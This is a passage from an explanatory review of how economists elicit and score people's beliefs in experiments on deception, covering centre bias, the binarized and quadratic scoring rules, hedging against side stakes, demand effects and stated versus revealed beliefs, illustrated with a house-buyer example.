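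The strongest evidence for a pull towards 50% (centre bias) comes from the comparison between groups. Removing the payment figures cut errors towards the centre from 28.3% to 5.8% of reports, a drop that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Within the Information group, errors towards the centre outnumbered errors towards the nearer extreme, but the difference was only borderline significant (*p* = 0.058). The Feedback treatment fits less well, because errors rose as students learned what they were earning, but most of the extra ones were towards 0 or 100%. The published article counts this treatment as further evidence of centre bias. *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), the working paper that preceded it, noted no pull to the centre at any point in the treatment, which seems the better reading of the figures.

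The two versions also differ in some of their numbers. For example, the rate of false reports in the No Information treatment is 20.6% in the working paper and 21.7% in the article. Only the working paper reports how much money the errors cost students. With an $8 prize, perfectly honest students would have earned an average of $6.27 from their first reports, and students who always answered 50% would have earned $6.00. The Information group earned $6.11 and the No Information group $6.21. The best treatment therefore earned students only ten cents more than the worst, although the average squared error in its reports was 60% lower. The theory had predicted that the incentives would be this flat, but not that students would report less honestly when shown them.

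The later reports, made after the balls were drawn, give limited evidence on whether payment details help more when people have to work something out. Few students did the calculation exactly, so Danz and colleagues counted reports more than 15 points from the correct answer. In the published article, these made up 33% of the Information group's reports and between 25% and 28% in most of the other treatments. The Information group still did worse, though the gap was smaller than for the easy question.

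### Choosing among the bare payments

The slider, the urns and the request for a "guess" might have confused people, so Danz and colleagues removed them for another 162 participants. These participants chose from 11 pairs of lottery tickets, each with one red and one blue ticket. The tickets had the same chances of winning as the binarized rule gives for reports of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. Participants made two decisions, knowing that the red ticket would count with a 20% chance in one and a 30% chance in the other, and each time picked the pair they liked best.

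To have the highest chance of the prize, participants should have picked the pair that corresponds to an honest report, but most did not. When the red ticket had a 20% chance of counting, 50.6% of participants chose a pair nearer the centre and 19.8% chose one nearer the closer extreme, so at most 30% can have chosen the best pair. With a 30% chance, the figures were 38.3% and 18.5%, leaving at most 43%. Nobody had told these participants which choice was best, which may be why they did worse than the students with the urns. But the payments alone don't lead people to the honest answer, so the rule depends on their believing the researcher's assurance. A later review by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, separates tests of behaviour inside a payment scheme from direct tests of this sort.

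Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the centre bias, which also held in their robustness checks. This makes a mistake in the original analysis unlikely, but it can't show that other people would behave the same way. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, tried to collect new data by asking people at a conference about outcomes in the UK National Lottery, whose odds can be calculated. The study recruited only eight of the planned 140 participants.

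### Binarized against quadratic

The binarized rule became popular partly because it had done well in its inventors' own experiment. Hossain and Okui asked people to predict the colour of a ball drawn from an urn whose contents they knew. Each participant made one paid prediction under the binarized rule and one under the quadratic money rule. Reports were closer to the true probability under the binarized rule, both overall and among risk-averse participants, the group it should help in theory.

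Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, point out or reveal two features of that experiment that weaken the result. Participants read about both rules before using either, so they could have guessed what the experiment was about. Hossain and Okui also excluded any report that missed the true probability by more than 20 points, unless it lay between that probability and 50%, and then dropped the least accurate 5% of answers. The first exclusion keeps large errors towards 50%, which the quadratic rule should produce, and discards other large errors, which either rule might produce.

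Erkal and colleagues repeated the comparison in Melbourne with 120 participants, gave each person only one rule to begin with, and excluded nobody. They too found the binarized rule more accurate. For probabilities of 10%, 25%, 75% and 90%, the average error among risk-averse people was 9 points under the binarized rule and 15 under the quadratic. Among the other participants, the two rules did not clearly differ in accuracy.

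These results do not contradict those from Pittsburgh, because the two experiments answer different questions. Honest reports of those four probabilities would lie 32.5 points from 50% on average. In Melbourne, risk-averse participants' reports lay 19 points away under the quadratic rule and 25 points away under the binarized rule. The binarized rule did better but still left a large pull towards 50%. The pull also appeared under that rule among risk-neutral participants (23 points) and risk-loving ones (21 points), who in theory have no reason to move towards 50%. All participants had an on-screen calculator for the payments. Erkal and colleagues did not include a group that knew nothing about the payments, so they could not measure the effect of payment information, as Danz and colleagues did. When Danz and colleagues tested this effect under the quadratic rule, displaying the payments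 raised false reports from 25.6% to 39.2% for probabilities other than 50%.

### Paid and unpaid questions

These results do not show that researchers should stop paying for accuracy. The No Information group could win the same $8 as everyone else, so the Pittsburgh experiment compared ways of describing a payment and did not test the effect of removing it.

Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026) made the second comparison in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*. They supplied the probabilities, as in the urn experiments, and elicited reports with the binarized rule, the matching method, or a plain question with no reward for accuracy. In the matching method, a person in effect says what known chance of a prize is as good as a bet on the event. The two paid methods took more time and effort, without a clear gain in accuracy. Errors were systematically larger under the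 binarized rule than with the plain question, and the matching method also did worse, though by less.

Participants who were good with probabilities made smaller errors under the matching method, but not under the binarized rule. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary from the research network that published the paper, people who found the matching method difficult often tried harder and became more accurate as a result.

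Danz and colleagues themselves cite several older experiments that support incentives, in which proper scoring rules did better than improper ones and paid reports did better than unpaid ones. Tests with known probabilities may also understate the benefit of payment, which is meant to make people think and to outweigh any motive for shading their answers. A participant who has just read "8 in 10" has nothing to work out and no reason to misreport it, whereas a buyer may be embarrassed to admit having believed all of a long sales pitch.

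The incentives are too weak to fully support that argument, because under the binarized rule a buyer loses almost nothing by adjusting a report slightly to avoid embarrassment. Complicated rules also introduce errors. In *Experimental methods*, a review of the field, Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021) judge the biases from complex methods to be about as serious as those from unpaid introspection. A plain question also works for statements that nobody can check before the experiment ends.

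In a study of deception, a plain question without payment for accuracy is therefore a reasonable default. A researcher who wants to pay can offer a prize and truthfully say that accuracy gives the best chance of winning it, without displaying the table of chances. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about this advice, because incentives that work only when people can't see them aren't working as economists designed them to. At the end of the No Information sessions, students could ask for the exact rule, and one of the 60 did.

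Danz and colleagues would prefer that researchers ask coarser questions with steeper rewards. Suppose a researcher needs to know only whether a buyer puts the chance that the basement stays dry above 80%, because below that the buyer would walk away. The researcher can offer a choice between a 20% chance of a prize if the basement stays dry and an 80% chance if it floods. The two are equally good for a buyer who believes 0.8. A buyer who believes 0.9 has an 18% chance of winning with the first and 8% with the second, so the wrong choice lowers the chance of winning by ten percentage points. Under the binarized rule, reporting 0.8 instead of 0.9 would lower it by one. However, the researcher learns only which side of 80% the buyer's belief is on.

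### What centre bias does to a deception score

The simplest description of centre bias is that every report lies a fixed fraction of the way from 50% to the belief:

*r* = 0.5 + λ(*p* − 0.5),

where *p* is the belief, *r* is the report and λ is a number between 0 and 1. An honest listener has λ = 1, and one who always answers 50% has λ = 0.

Take the false statement "the basement stays dry". The deception score is the listener's final belief minus the baseline belief. If the researcher uses reports instead, the two halves cancel and the score becomes

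*r*(after) − *r*(baseline) = λ[*p*(after) − *p*(baseline)].

For a true statement the signs reverse, but λ still multiplies the whole score. With λ = 0.8, every seller's score shrinks by a fifth. This does not change the ranking of sellers or which buyers count as misled and which as informed, even when the researcher adds up distances over several facts. With squared distances, however, λ can change a score's sign. The buyer who learned about a garage and believed a lie about the basement had a squared score of +0.26. That score falls to +0.13 with λ = 0.8 and turns negative when λ is below about 0.43.

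A score that uses only the final report, with no baseline, is distorted differently. It makes badly misled listeners look less misled than they are and well-informed listeners look less informed. With λ = 0.8, a buyer whose belief that the basement is dry has dropped to 0.05 reports 0.14. This almost triples the apparent error and makes the buyer's caution look like lingering trust in the seller.

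The result about rankings depends on λ being the same for everyone and for both questions. The statement is false in all of the invented cases below.

| Case | Beliefs | λ | Reports | Score from beliefs | Score from reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller A's buyers | 0.50 → 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.50 → 0.68 | +0.30 | +0.18 |
| Seller B's buyers | 0.50 → 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.50 → 0.725 | +0.25 | +0.225 |
| A buyer who grows more cautious | 0.80 → 0.85 | 0.85, then 0.70 | 0.755 → 0.745 | +0.05 | −0.01 |

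Seller A misleads people more than seller B does but gets the lower score, because A's buyers shade their answers more. This could easily happen if A's buyers came from a website that displays the payment table and B's from one that doesn't, or if the two groups differed in numerical skill. Assigning buyers to sellers at random and giving everyone the same instructions removes the problem on average. The buyer in the last row has been misled but counts as slightly better informed. Random assignment doesn't remove that error, though a comparison group that answers both questions without hearing a seller would help reveal it. In the Pittsburgh Feedback treatment, people changed how they reported within a few rounds of seeing their earnings, so it would be wise not to display any winnings between the two questions.

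Even for a single group, λ may depend on the belief. From their urn data, Danz and colleagues estimate that the centre has a weight of 0.289 in reports when the stated probability was 20% or 80%, and 0.149 when it was 30% or 70%. In the notation used here, λ is 0.711 and 0.851 respectively. A belief of 0.70 then produces an average report of 0.67, and a belief of 0.80 produces one of 0.71. When a seller moves buyers' beliefs from 0.50 to 0.70, their reports move by 85% of that shift, but when the beliefs move from 0.70 to 0.80, the reports move by only 43% of it. Scores would therefore understate the effect of speakers who strengthen a false belief that people already hold.

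Danz and colleagues also tested how centre bias affects the conclusions of a real study. Niederle and Vesterlund had found in 2007 that men were more confident than women of winning a tournament at adding numbers, and that this partly explained why more men entered. In a new version with 142 students, those who saw no payment figures gave the same result: men put their chance of coming first 15 points higher than women did, allowing for performance. Among students who saw the figures, the gap was 4 points and could have been due to chance, and confidence no longer explained any of the difference in entry. The samples were small, and the two gaps differ by 11 points with a standard error of about 8, so this experiment alone doesn't prove that the payment figures closed the gap. The result is consistent with the urn experiments, though.

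With a few questions of known probability, a researcher can estimate an average λ and divide the average score by it, but individual scores are harder to correct. In another version of their model, Danz and colleagues suppose that some people answer 50% and the rest answer honestly. If a fifth of buyers answer 50% to both questions, the average shift shrinks by 20%, just as it would if every buyer shaded by a fifth. But those buyers score zero however badly the seller misled them, and rescaling cannot recover their true scores. A count of misled buyers would therefore be too low by a fifth, whereas uniform shading would leave the count unchanged. Danz and colleagues tried to reconstruct the confidence gap from the centre-biased reports and failed.

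### When 50% means "I don't know"

People answer exactly 50% too often. *Lossed in translation*, a paper on correcting reports for loss aversion, cites an experiment by Theo Offerman and colleagues in which 93 people reported known probabilities under the quadratic rule. They gave that answer 15.3% of the time, more than three times as often as they should have. Ordinary risk aversion doesn't explain this, because it would make a person with a belief of 0.60 report something like 0.58, not 0.50.

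Some people answer 50% to play safe. In the published Pittsburgh results, when the balls pointed to a fairly high or fairly low probability, 11.6% of reports in the Information group were exactly 50%, compared with 2.9% in the No Information group. So about three quarters of the 50s in the Information group seem to have been a response to the payments. But the students had an urn in front of them and could work out an answer. A buyer who has never thought about damp may say 50% because they have no idea, and the researcher will record the same number for a buyer who has weighed the evidence and found it even.

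Wolff and Bauer's (2018) model can help describe a buyer with no settled view. In it, a person has a spread of possible probabilities rather than direct access to one, and each report or decision uses a single draw from that spread. The buyer could therefore report 0.4 at one time and 0.7 at another without learning anything in between, and could act on a different belief from the one just reported. For such a buyer, a small change between the first question and the second is weak evidence that the seller had any effect.

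Treating "I don't know" as a belief of 0.50 can even reverse a score. Suppose a buyer is asked before a conversation how likely it is that a basement is dry. The question is new to them, so they say 0.50, though if they had to bet, they would reason that most basements are dry and settle on 0.70. The seller then accidentally mentions a storm, and the buyer, who has now formed an opinion, says 0.60. The basement floods. Based on the two reports, the buyer seems to have been misled by 0.10, but the conversation moved their belief 0.10 closer to the truth.

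A separate "I don't know" box would keep the two meanings apart, and so would asking for a range, such as "between 40% and 80%", alongside the number. With the box, the researcher has to decide what to do with the people who tick it. Dropping them from the data could remove evidence that a seller succeeded. For example, a seller who can't persuade a buyer that the basement is dry may still be able to confuse the buyer with irrelevant detail, so that someone who was fairly sure beforehand that it flooded ticks "I don't know" afterwards.

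## Hedging, side stakes and the effects of being asked

In an experiment on deception, a buyer often has to decide whether to buy the house as well as answer questions about it. To make the decision matter, the researcher may pay buyers according to how the purchase turns out. If the researcher also pays for accurate answers, both payments depend on the condition of the basement, and the buyer can use one to insure against a loss on the other. Economists call this hedging.

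### A buyer who insures the purchase

Suppose a buyer with square-root utility believes with probability 0.60 that the basement stays dry. The researcher uses the quadratic rule to pay up to $10 for the buyer's reported probability, *r*. If the buyer has nothing else at stake, risk aversion makes the best report about 0.58, slightly below the belief.

Now suppose the buyer has also made a purchase that pays $10 if the basement stays dry and nothing if it floods. The buyer chooses *r* to maximise

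0.6 √(10 + 10[1 − (1 − *r*)²]) + 0.4 √(10[1 − *r*²]).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

0.6/0.4 = [*r*/(1 − *r*)] × √{[2 − (1 − *r*)²] / (1 − *r*²)}.

The left side is 1.5. At *r* = 0.50 the right side is √(1.75/0.75), or about 1.53, which is slightly too high, so the best report is just under 0.50. An honest report of 0.60 would leave the buyer with $18.40 if the basement stays dry and $6.40 if it floods. Reporting 0.50 changes those sums to $17.50 and $7.50, so the buyer gives up 10 cents on average and has $1.10 more if the basement floods.

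If the basement in fact floods, and the seller has raised the buyer's belief from 0.50 to 0.60, the true deception score is +0.10. The score from the reports depends on when the buyer acquires the stake:

| Purchase pays $10 if the basement stays dry | Report before | Report after | Score from reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purchase | 0.50 | 0.58 | +0.08 |
| Purchase made between the two questions | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
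| Same stake at both questions | 0.41 | 0.50 | +0.08 |

A constant stake lowers both reports but barely changes the difference between them, whereas a stake that appears after the first question hides the deception completely. A sales experiment naturally creates this second kind of stake, because the buyer answers a question, hears the seller, makes an offer and answers again. The people who make offers also tend to be those whom the seller has persuaded, so hedging would be most likely to hide the most successful deceptions.

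The binarized rule gives no protection here. A $10 prize adds √20 − √10, or 1.31, to the buyer's utility if the purchase has already paid off, but √10, or 3.16, if it has not. The buyer therefore values the prize more if the basement floods. The odds of the buyer's best report equal the odds of their belief multiplied by 1.31/3.16, so a buyer with a belief of 0.60 does best to report 0.38.

### When people hedge in the laboratory

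A real buyer may not notice that the two payments offset each other. In *Belief elicitation in experiments*, Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010) tested whether people do by comparing a "hedging-prone" design, which paid participants for both their decisions and their guesses, with a "hedging-proof" one, which paid for only one of the two, chosen at random. They doubled the exchange rate in the second design to keep average earnings about the same.

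Their first experiment used a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves before the other. If the first mover defects, both earn 10 points. If the first mover cooperates, the second can cooperate too, which gives each 14, or defect, which gives the first mover 7 and the second 17. Sixty participants in London made a choice for each role. Between the two choices, they guessed how many of the nine others in the room had cooperated as second movers. A first mover who cooperates gains only if the second mover does too, and can hedge against defection by guessing that few of the others cooperated.

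Nobody seems to have hedged. In the hedging-prone design, 16 of 30 participants cooperated as first movers, compared with 17 of 30 in the other design. The cooperators' average guesses were 6.13 and 6.18. No participant mentioned hedging in the questionnaire afterwards, although eight of the 30 in the hedging-prone group said they had made their guess less extreme to reduce risk within the guessing task itself. The incentive to hedge was weak, however, because people with ordinary levels of risk aversion would benefit from it only if their beliefs fell within a narrow range.

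The second experiment, in Copenhagen, made hedging as obvious as possible. Two players each chose X or Y and earned nothing if they chose the same letter. If they chose differently, the one who chose X got 16 points and the one who chose Y got 14. Each also guessed the other's choice and stated how certain they were, for up to 15 more points. A player who chose X could secure at least 15 points by guessing with full certainty that the other player would also choose X. Guessing Y with full certainty would instead earn that player 31 points or nothing.

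Of the 40 participants paid for both tasks, 32.5% made a fully certain guess that insured their choice, compared with 16.2% of the 74 participants in the hedging-proof versions. Blanco and colleagues ran two statistical tests on this difference, and one fell just short of the usual significance threshold while the other just met it (*p* = 0.058 and 0.048), so the choices alone are modest evidence. The questionnaires are more convincing, because 15 of the 40 explained how to hedge, compared with two of the 74. Of those 15, 11 had hedged.

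Some participants who understood the hedge expected others to use it and changed their own choices accordingly. This wouldn't matter in a study with one buyer and one seller, but it could if several buyers were bidding for the same house.

When a purchase and a paid report concern the same basement, a single event decides both payments, which makes the setup closer to the Copenhagen game than to the London one. People would spot the chance to hedge most easily if both decisions appeared on the same screen. Whether they hedge also depends on the other options shown. When Blanco and colleagues added a safe guess to a simpler version of the game, many people chose it and hedging almost vanished, even though hedging would have paid them better.

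### Bonuses and side bets

Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, the working paper behind their 2013 article, used dice to measure how much a stake changes people's reports. They recruited 301 current and former university students in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, where the exchange rate let them pay large sums by local standards. Participants reported on 30 events with probabilities from 3% to 90%, and the quadratic rule paid up to 4,000 CFA francs, or about $9.

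Two groups also received a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened. Two others could bet any part of another 2,000 francs on the event, and got back twice or four times their bet if it happened. One group had its accuracy payments multiplied by ten, which raised the maximum above a graduate's average monthly starting salary. The last group imagined those high payments but received a flat fee.

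The table shows the reports implied by the curves that Armantier and Treich fitted to the answers about the simplest events.

| Condition | True chance 25% | True chance 60% | True chance 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No side stake | 31% | 57% | 84% |
| Bonus of 2,000 francs | 32% | 54% | 79% |
| Bonus of 8,000 francs | 32% | 50% | 74% |
| Optional bet, doubled | 36% | 55% | 78% |
| Optional bet, quadrupled | 33% | 51% | 73% |
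| Accuracy payments ten times higher | 43% | 53% | 67% |
| Imaginary payments | 27% | 59% | 88% |

For likely events, the bonuses lowered reports, but by less than the theory predicts. For unlikely events, they made almost no difference. Suppose a seller raises a buyer's belief in a false statement from 0.25 to 0.90, so the true score is +0.65. Based on these results, the score calculated from the buyer's reports would be +0.53 with no stake, and +0.43 if the buyer acquired the large stake between the two questions.

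The optional bet resembles a purchase whose size the buyer can choose, such as how much to spend on books to keep in the basement. In theory it can make the report useless. Suppose each dollar bet wins a dollar if the basement stays dry and is lost if it floods. Raising the reported chance of a dry basement also moves money from the flood outcome to the dry one, and at a report of 0.50 it does so at the same one-for-one rate. Over a range of beliefs, a risk-averse buyer should therefore keep the report at exactly 0.50 and adjust only the bet. If a seller made the buyer more confident within that range, the bet would grow but the report would not change. In practice, participants in Ouagadougou bet something even on unlikely events and rarely bet everything on likely ones, and their reports continued to rise with the true chance.

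The last two rows of the table show how the accuracy payments themselves affected reports. Multiplying these payments by ten produced the largest distortion of all, with a 90% chance reported as 67%. Imaginary payments produced the smallest distortion but noisier answers. The unexplained spread around the fitted curve was 13 percentage points, compared with 11 in the group with ordinary payments. Armantier and Treich suggest that researchers might prefer unpaid questions if they can accept more noise in return for less bias.

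### What the remedies can do

**Paying one task at random.** If a coin flip decides whether the buyer is paid for the purchase or for the report, the buyer can't use one payment to offset a loss on the other. The square-root buyer then reports 0.58 again. In Copenhagen, this design halved the number of choices that looked like hedging. Most of the remaining ones seem to have come from confusion or guesswork, but a few participants deliberately made sure they would be right in one of the two tasks, to have an even chance of being paid whatever the other player did. That is understandable if they didn't trust their own guess, though it is a poor strategy for someone with a definite belief.

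Random payment also fails when the question is about the participant's own choice. Pęski and Stewart (2025), in *Nondistortionary belief elicitation*, point out that people may choose badly on purpose to earn more for predicting how their choice turns out. Suppose exactly one of four houses has a dry basement, and a buyer thinks the probabilities of each being the dry one are 40%, 30%, 30% and 0%. The researcher pays $5 for picking the dry house and up to $10, by the quadratic rule, for reporting the probability that the pick was right. If the buyer picks the first house and answers honestly, the expected payment is $2.00 + $7.60 = $9.60. If the buyer picks the house they are sure will flood and reports a probability of zero, it is $10. Paying only one of the two rewards, chosen by a coin flip, halves these totals to $4.80 and $5, so the bad choice still earns more.

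One solution is to ask about a fixed statement, such as "the basement of the first house stays dry", whichever house the buyer picks. If the researcher wants the buyer's confidence in their own pick, the list of choices between a bet and a lottery works, because a buyer earns more from a bet on a pick that is more likely to be right. But Pęski and Stewart prove that for some questions, every payment formula distorts the choice. An example is asking participants in a test with several questions how likely their total score is to exceed a given number. A researcher who pays buyers for each correct judgment about a house should therefore not also pay them to predict whether they got at least seven out of ten.

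**Using separate participants.** The researcher can show the same sales conversation to two randomly chosen groups and ask one to decide whether to buy and the other to report beliefs, so that nobody has two payments to balance. However, the researcher then can't tell whether the individuals who believed the seller were the ones who bought. People who aren't deciding whether to buy may also interpret the conversation differently. Blanco and colleagues cite an experiment on asset markets in which traders and paid observers predicted prices about equally well, while Armantier and Treich cite another in which observers of a game made different predictions from its players. Neither experiment involved a seller trying to mislead anyone.

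Many researchers make the accuracy payment small compared with the payment for the decision. Blanco and colleagues think this may reduce hedging but can't eliminate it, and it also gives people less reason to take the question seriously. For the square-root buyer, it makes the report less accurate. If the purchase still pays $10 but the accuracy payment is at most $1, the best report falls from 0.50 to 0.31, because the buyer has the same large risk to insure and a smaller payment to insure it with. To bring the report closer to the belief, the researcher has to reduce the stakes of the purchase.

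Outside the laboratory, that is impossible. Someone buying a real house has far more money at stake in the basement than any researcher could pay for a report, and the researcher usually doesn't know about the buyer's insurance, savings or other plans. Armantier and Treich conclude that payments for accuracy may fail to recover beliefs in such settings. An unpaid question avoids the financial motive for hedging but leaves a psychological one. Blanco and colleagues note that people may hedge just to be right about something, or state a belief that justifies what they have done. A buyer who has already signed may insist that the basement is dry, which would bias the report in the opposite direction from hedging.

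### Detecting the direction of a misreport

A researcher who can't remove a stake may still be able to find out which way it pushes the answer. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) proposes a test that needs one extra choice. The test covers people who stand to gain or lose money from an event and people who simply care about it, such as a Democrat asked how likely the Democratic candidate is to win.

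The researcher first asks for a probability under the binarized rule. In Tsakas's model the report satisfies

*r*/(1 − *r*) = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (value of the prize if the statement is true) / (value of the prize if it is false).

A person's reported probability is too high if they would value the prize more were the statement true, and too low if they would value it more were the statement false. The earlier calculation for the binarized rule, with a ratio of 1.31 to 3.16, is an example of the second case.

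To find out which case applies, the researcher needs some action that makes the event more likely. For the election, it could be a donation to the Democratic campaign. For the basement, it could be installing a pump. The researcher then offers a choice between two coin flips:

- **Together:** heads, the person wins the prize and the researcher installs the pump; tails, neither happens.
- **Apart:** heads, the person wins the prize and there is no pump; tails, the researcher installs the pump and there is no prize.

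The prize and the pump each have a one-half chance under either choice, so the choice can't make the basement any drier. It affects only whether the prize arrives when the basement is more likely to be dry. Someone who values money more in that case will choose "together", and the probability they reported was too high. Someone who chooses "apart" reported too low a probability, and someone who is indifferent reported honestly.

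Suppose the pump would raise the buyer's belief from 0.60 to 0.80. With the $10 purchase and a $10 prize, "together" has an expected utility of 3.05 and "apart" has 3.24. The buyer chooses "apart", which correctly shows that 0.38 was too low. The researcher doesn't need to know how much difference the pump makes, only that the buyer thinks it helps. To prevent the second task from distorting the first, the researcher pays for one of the two, chosen at random, and flips the coin only if the second task is chosen.

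Tsakas proves the result but doesn't try it on people. The test gives only a direction, so a researcher could say that the seller misled the buyer by more than the reports suggest, but not by how much more. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities (2022)* aims to recover the belief itself, using a related "proxy" whose value to the person shouldn't depend on the event. Tsakas's test also requires an event that somebody can still influence, so it could be used for next spring's flood, which a pump can affect, but not for whether the house had a garage on the day of the viewing.

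The model also leaves out the enjoyment someone may get from giving a particular answer, whatever the facts. It includes only how much people care about money and about what turns out to be true. A supporter who likes saying that their candidate will win might value the prize equally under either result, and the two coin flips would then fail to reveal the exaggeration.

### What the opening question does

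Even without payments or loyalties, a question can change what it is supposed to measure. A buyer who is asked "How likely is it that the basement stays dry?" before meeting the seller learns that the basement matters in the study. This may put them on guard, so that they ask about the basement or listen more carefully when the seller mentions it. If so, the before-and-after score would probably understate how much the same seller misleads buyers who weren't asked the question beforehand.

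The first answer can also act as an anchor. Suppose a buyer first reports 0.50, comes to believe 0.80, and moves the second report a fifth of the way back towards the first to seem consistent. The second report is then 0.74, and the score is +0.24 instead of +0.30. This resembles centre bias, except that the pull is towards the buyer's own earlier answer rather than 50%. Researchers can make earlier answers harder to recall by mixing in other tasks. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating (2024)*, participants completed 22 tasks in random order within each treatment, partly to avoid answering closely related questions in a row.

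Experiments on games, several of which Blanco and colleagues review, give mixed evidence about whether asking people for their beliefs changes their behaviour. In a prisoner's dilemma run by Rachel Croson, people who had to state their beliefs, without payment for accuracy, were more likely to choose the option that earned them more whatever the other player did. In another study, being asked made people less responsive to differences in payoffs. Two further experiments found no significant change. Paying for accurate answers may have a stronger effect than only asking. Pęski and Stewart cite a repeated game in which such payments changed how people played, possibly by making them think harder.

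For a deception study, that extra thought is a problem as well as a benefit. A buyer who can earn $10 for an accurate report may reread the seller's messages and notice that "it's bone dry" refers only to August. The report may accurately measure that buyer's belief but not what most readers of a sales pitch would believe, because they aren't paid to examine it.

Researchers can measure the effect of the opening question by asking it of a randomly chosen half of the participants and comparing everyone's final answers. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) reports six studies that made comparisons of this kind. Some people answered a question both before and after reading the experimental material, while others answered only afterwards. The two designs generally gave the same estimates of the material's effect, but asking twice made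 those estimates considerably more precise. This is good evidence that an opening question does little harm in an ordinary survey experiment. It is weaker evidence for conversations, where a buyer can then ask the seller about the basement because the opening question mentioned it.

### Answers meant to please, and answers meant to cheer

Participants may also work out what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who suspects that a study is about dishonest sellers might report more doubt than they feel. Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth measured how large this effect could be in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018). In 11 standard tasks, they told some people that the researchers expected higher answers than usual, and others that the researchers expected lower ones. The two groups' answers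 differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. When the researchers openly asked for high or low answers as a favour, the difference was about 0.6 standard deviations.

If buyers' reports have a standard deviation of 0.25, those gaps come to about 0.03 and 0.15 on the probability scale. A hint about the study's purpose would not account for a deception score of +0.10, but an open request could. The Copenhagen experiment included a small test of the same kind. One version of its hedging-proof instructions explained at length why participants should not try to use one task to insure the other. Choices that looked like hedging made up 16.7% of the total in that version and 15.4% in the version without the explanation, so participants don't seem to have been trying hard to do what the experimenters wanted.

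A comparison group helps here as well. If people who talk to an honest seller and people who talk to a dishonest one have the same idea of what the researcher wants, the effect on their reports should largely cancel when the two groups are compared. It won't cancel if the dishonest seller's behaviour reveals the study's purpose.

Loyalty can produce larger distortions. Tsakas gives the example of Democrats and Republicans, who answer factual questions about politics very differently. They may hold different beliefs, or they may be "cheerleading", answering to support their side. John Bullock, Alan Gerber and colleagues separated the two in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015) by paying some respondents small sums for correct answers. The payments cut the gap between the parties by more than half. When respondents could also earn a smaller sum for admitting they didn't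 know, the gap shrank by about four fifths. Many of the partisan answers had apparently come from people with no firm belief.

An unpaid question is a reasonable default when the claim is about a basement, but it is riskier when the claim is about a politician. Subtracting a baseline removes the effect of loyalty that stays constant between the two questions, but not the effect of loyalty that the speaker has stirred up. A rousing speech containing a false claim about crime could raise listeners' reports from 0.5 to 0.7 because they now believe the claim, or because they feel more strongly about the party making it. To separate the two, a researcher could pay a random half of the audience for accuracy and check how much of the increase remains in that half.

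## Comparing what people say they believe with what they choose

Money, loyalty and the wish to please can all distort a buyer's answers, so a researcher might prefer to infer the buyer's beliefs from what they do. Someone who gives up a Saturday to see a house presumably thinks the trip is worthwhile. A belief inferred from a choice is called a revealed belief, and one given in answer to a question is called a stated belief.

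### What a choice can reveal

Suppose a buyer wants a quiet street and visits a house whenever they think the chance of a quiet street is above 50%. As with the coarser payment rules, the researcher learns only which side of the threshold the belief is on. If the street is in fact noisy, a seller who raises the buyer's belief from 55% to 95% misleads them badly, but a score based on visits would record no effect because the buyer would have visited anyway. Raising the belief from 49% to 51% hardly misleads the buyer, but the score would record the largest possible effect because the decision changes.

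The researcher also has to know where the threshold is, and that depends on what the buyer wants. Let a visit be worth *G* to the buyer if the street is quiet, and let it cost them *L* if the street is noisy. With a belief of *p*, the visit is worthwhile if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means

*p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

A buyer who lives nearby and must move next month might have *G* = 4 and *L* = 1, and would visit at any belief above 0.2. A buyer who would have to fly in might have *G* = 1 and *L* = 4, and would need a belief above 0.8. If the local buyer's belief is 0.3 and the distant buyer's is 0.7, only the local buyer visits. A researcher who assumed a threshold of 0.5 for both would wrongly conclude that the local buyer was more optimistic.

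Different combinations of beliefs and wants can lead to the same choice, so the choice alone isn't enough to tell which combination produced it. Economists call this an identification problem. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other can accept the split or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. A generous offer may come from a generous person, or from a selfish one who expects the other player to reject anything less.

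Speakers can create the same ambiguity without meaning to. If the seller offers to pay the train fare, *L* falls and more people visit, though nobody's belief about the street has changed. A score based on visits would count the offer as deception.

The list of choices between a bet and a lottery avoids the problem by offering the same prize on both sides and using a hundred thresholds instead of one. But the researcher invented those choices, and the buyer may treat them as just another way of answering a question. The buyer cares about whether to visit or make an offer, and that choice usually has one threshold, which the researcher doesn't know.

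### Whether choices follow stated beliefs

In a laboratory game, the researcher sets the payoffs, so they can work out which action is best for a player, given the player's stated belief. Economists call that action the best response. The calculation normally assumes that players care only about their own average earnings.

In Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's (2008) *Stated beliefs and play in normal-form games*, participants played 14 two-person games in which each player had three actions. They also stated how likely they thought the opponent was to take each action. On average, they did not choose the best response to their stated beliefs in almost half of the games. Someone choosing at random would fail to do so two thirds of the time.

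People's stated beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than their actions did. According to the working paper, also called *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, participants seemed to pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when stating beliefs than when playing. Similarly, a buyer might consider what a seller stands to gain from a remark when a researcher asks about the remark, but not when deciding whether to make an offer.

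Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, found more agreement between stated beliefs and choices. Their 28 students played a single game 60 times, always with the same partner. In each round, players chose green or red after reporting how likely their partner was to choose each colour. They earned up to ten cents for each report under the quadratic rule. About 75% of choices were best responses to the belief just stated, compared with the 50% that random choices would produce.

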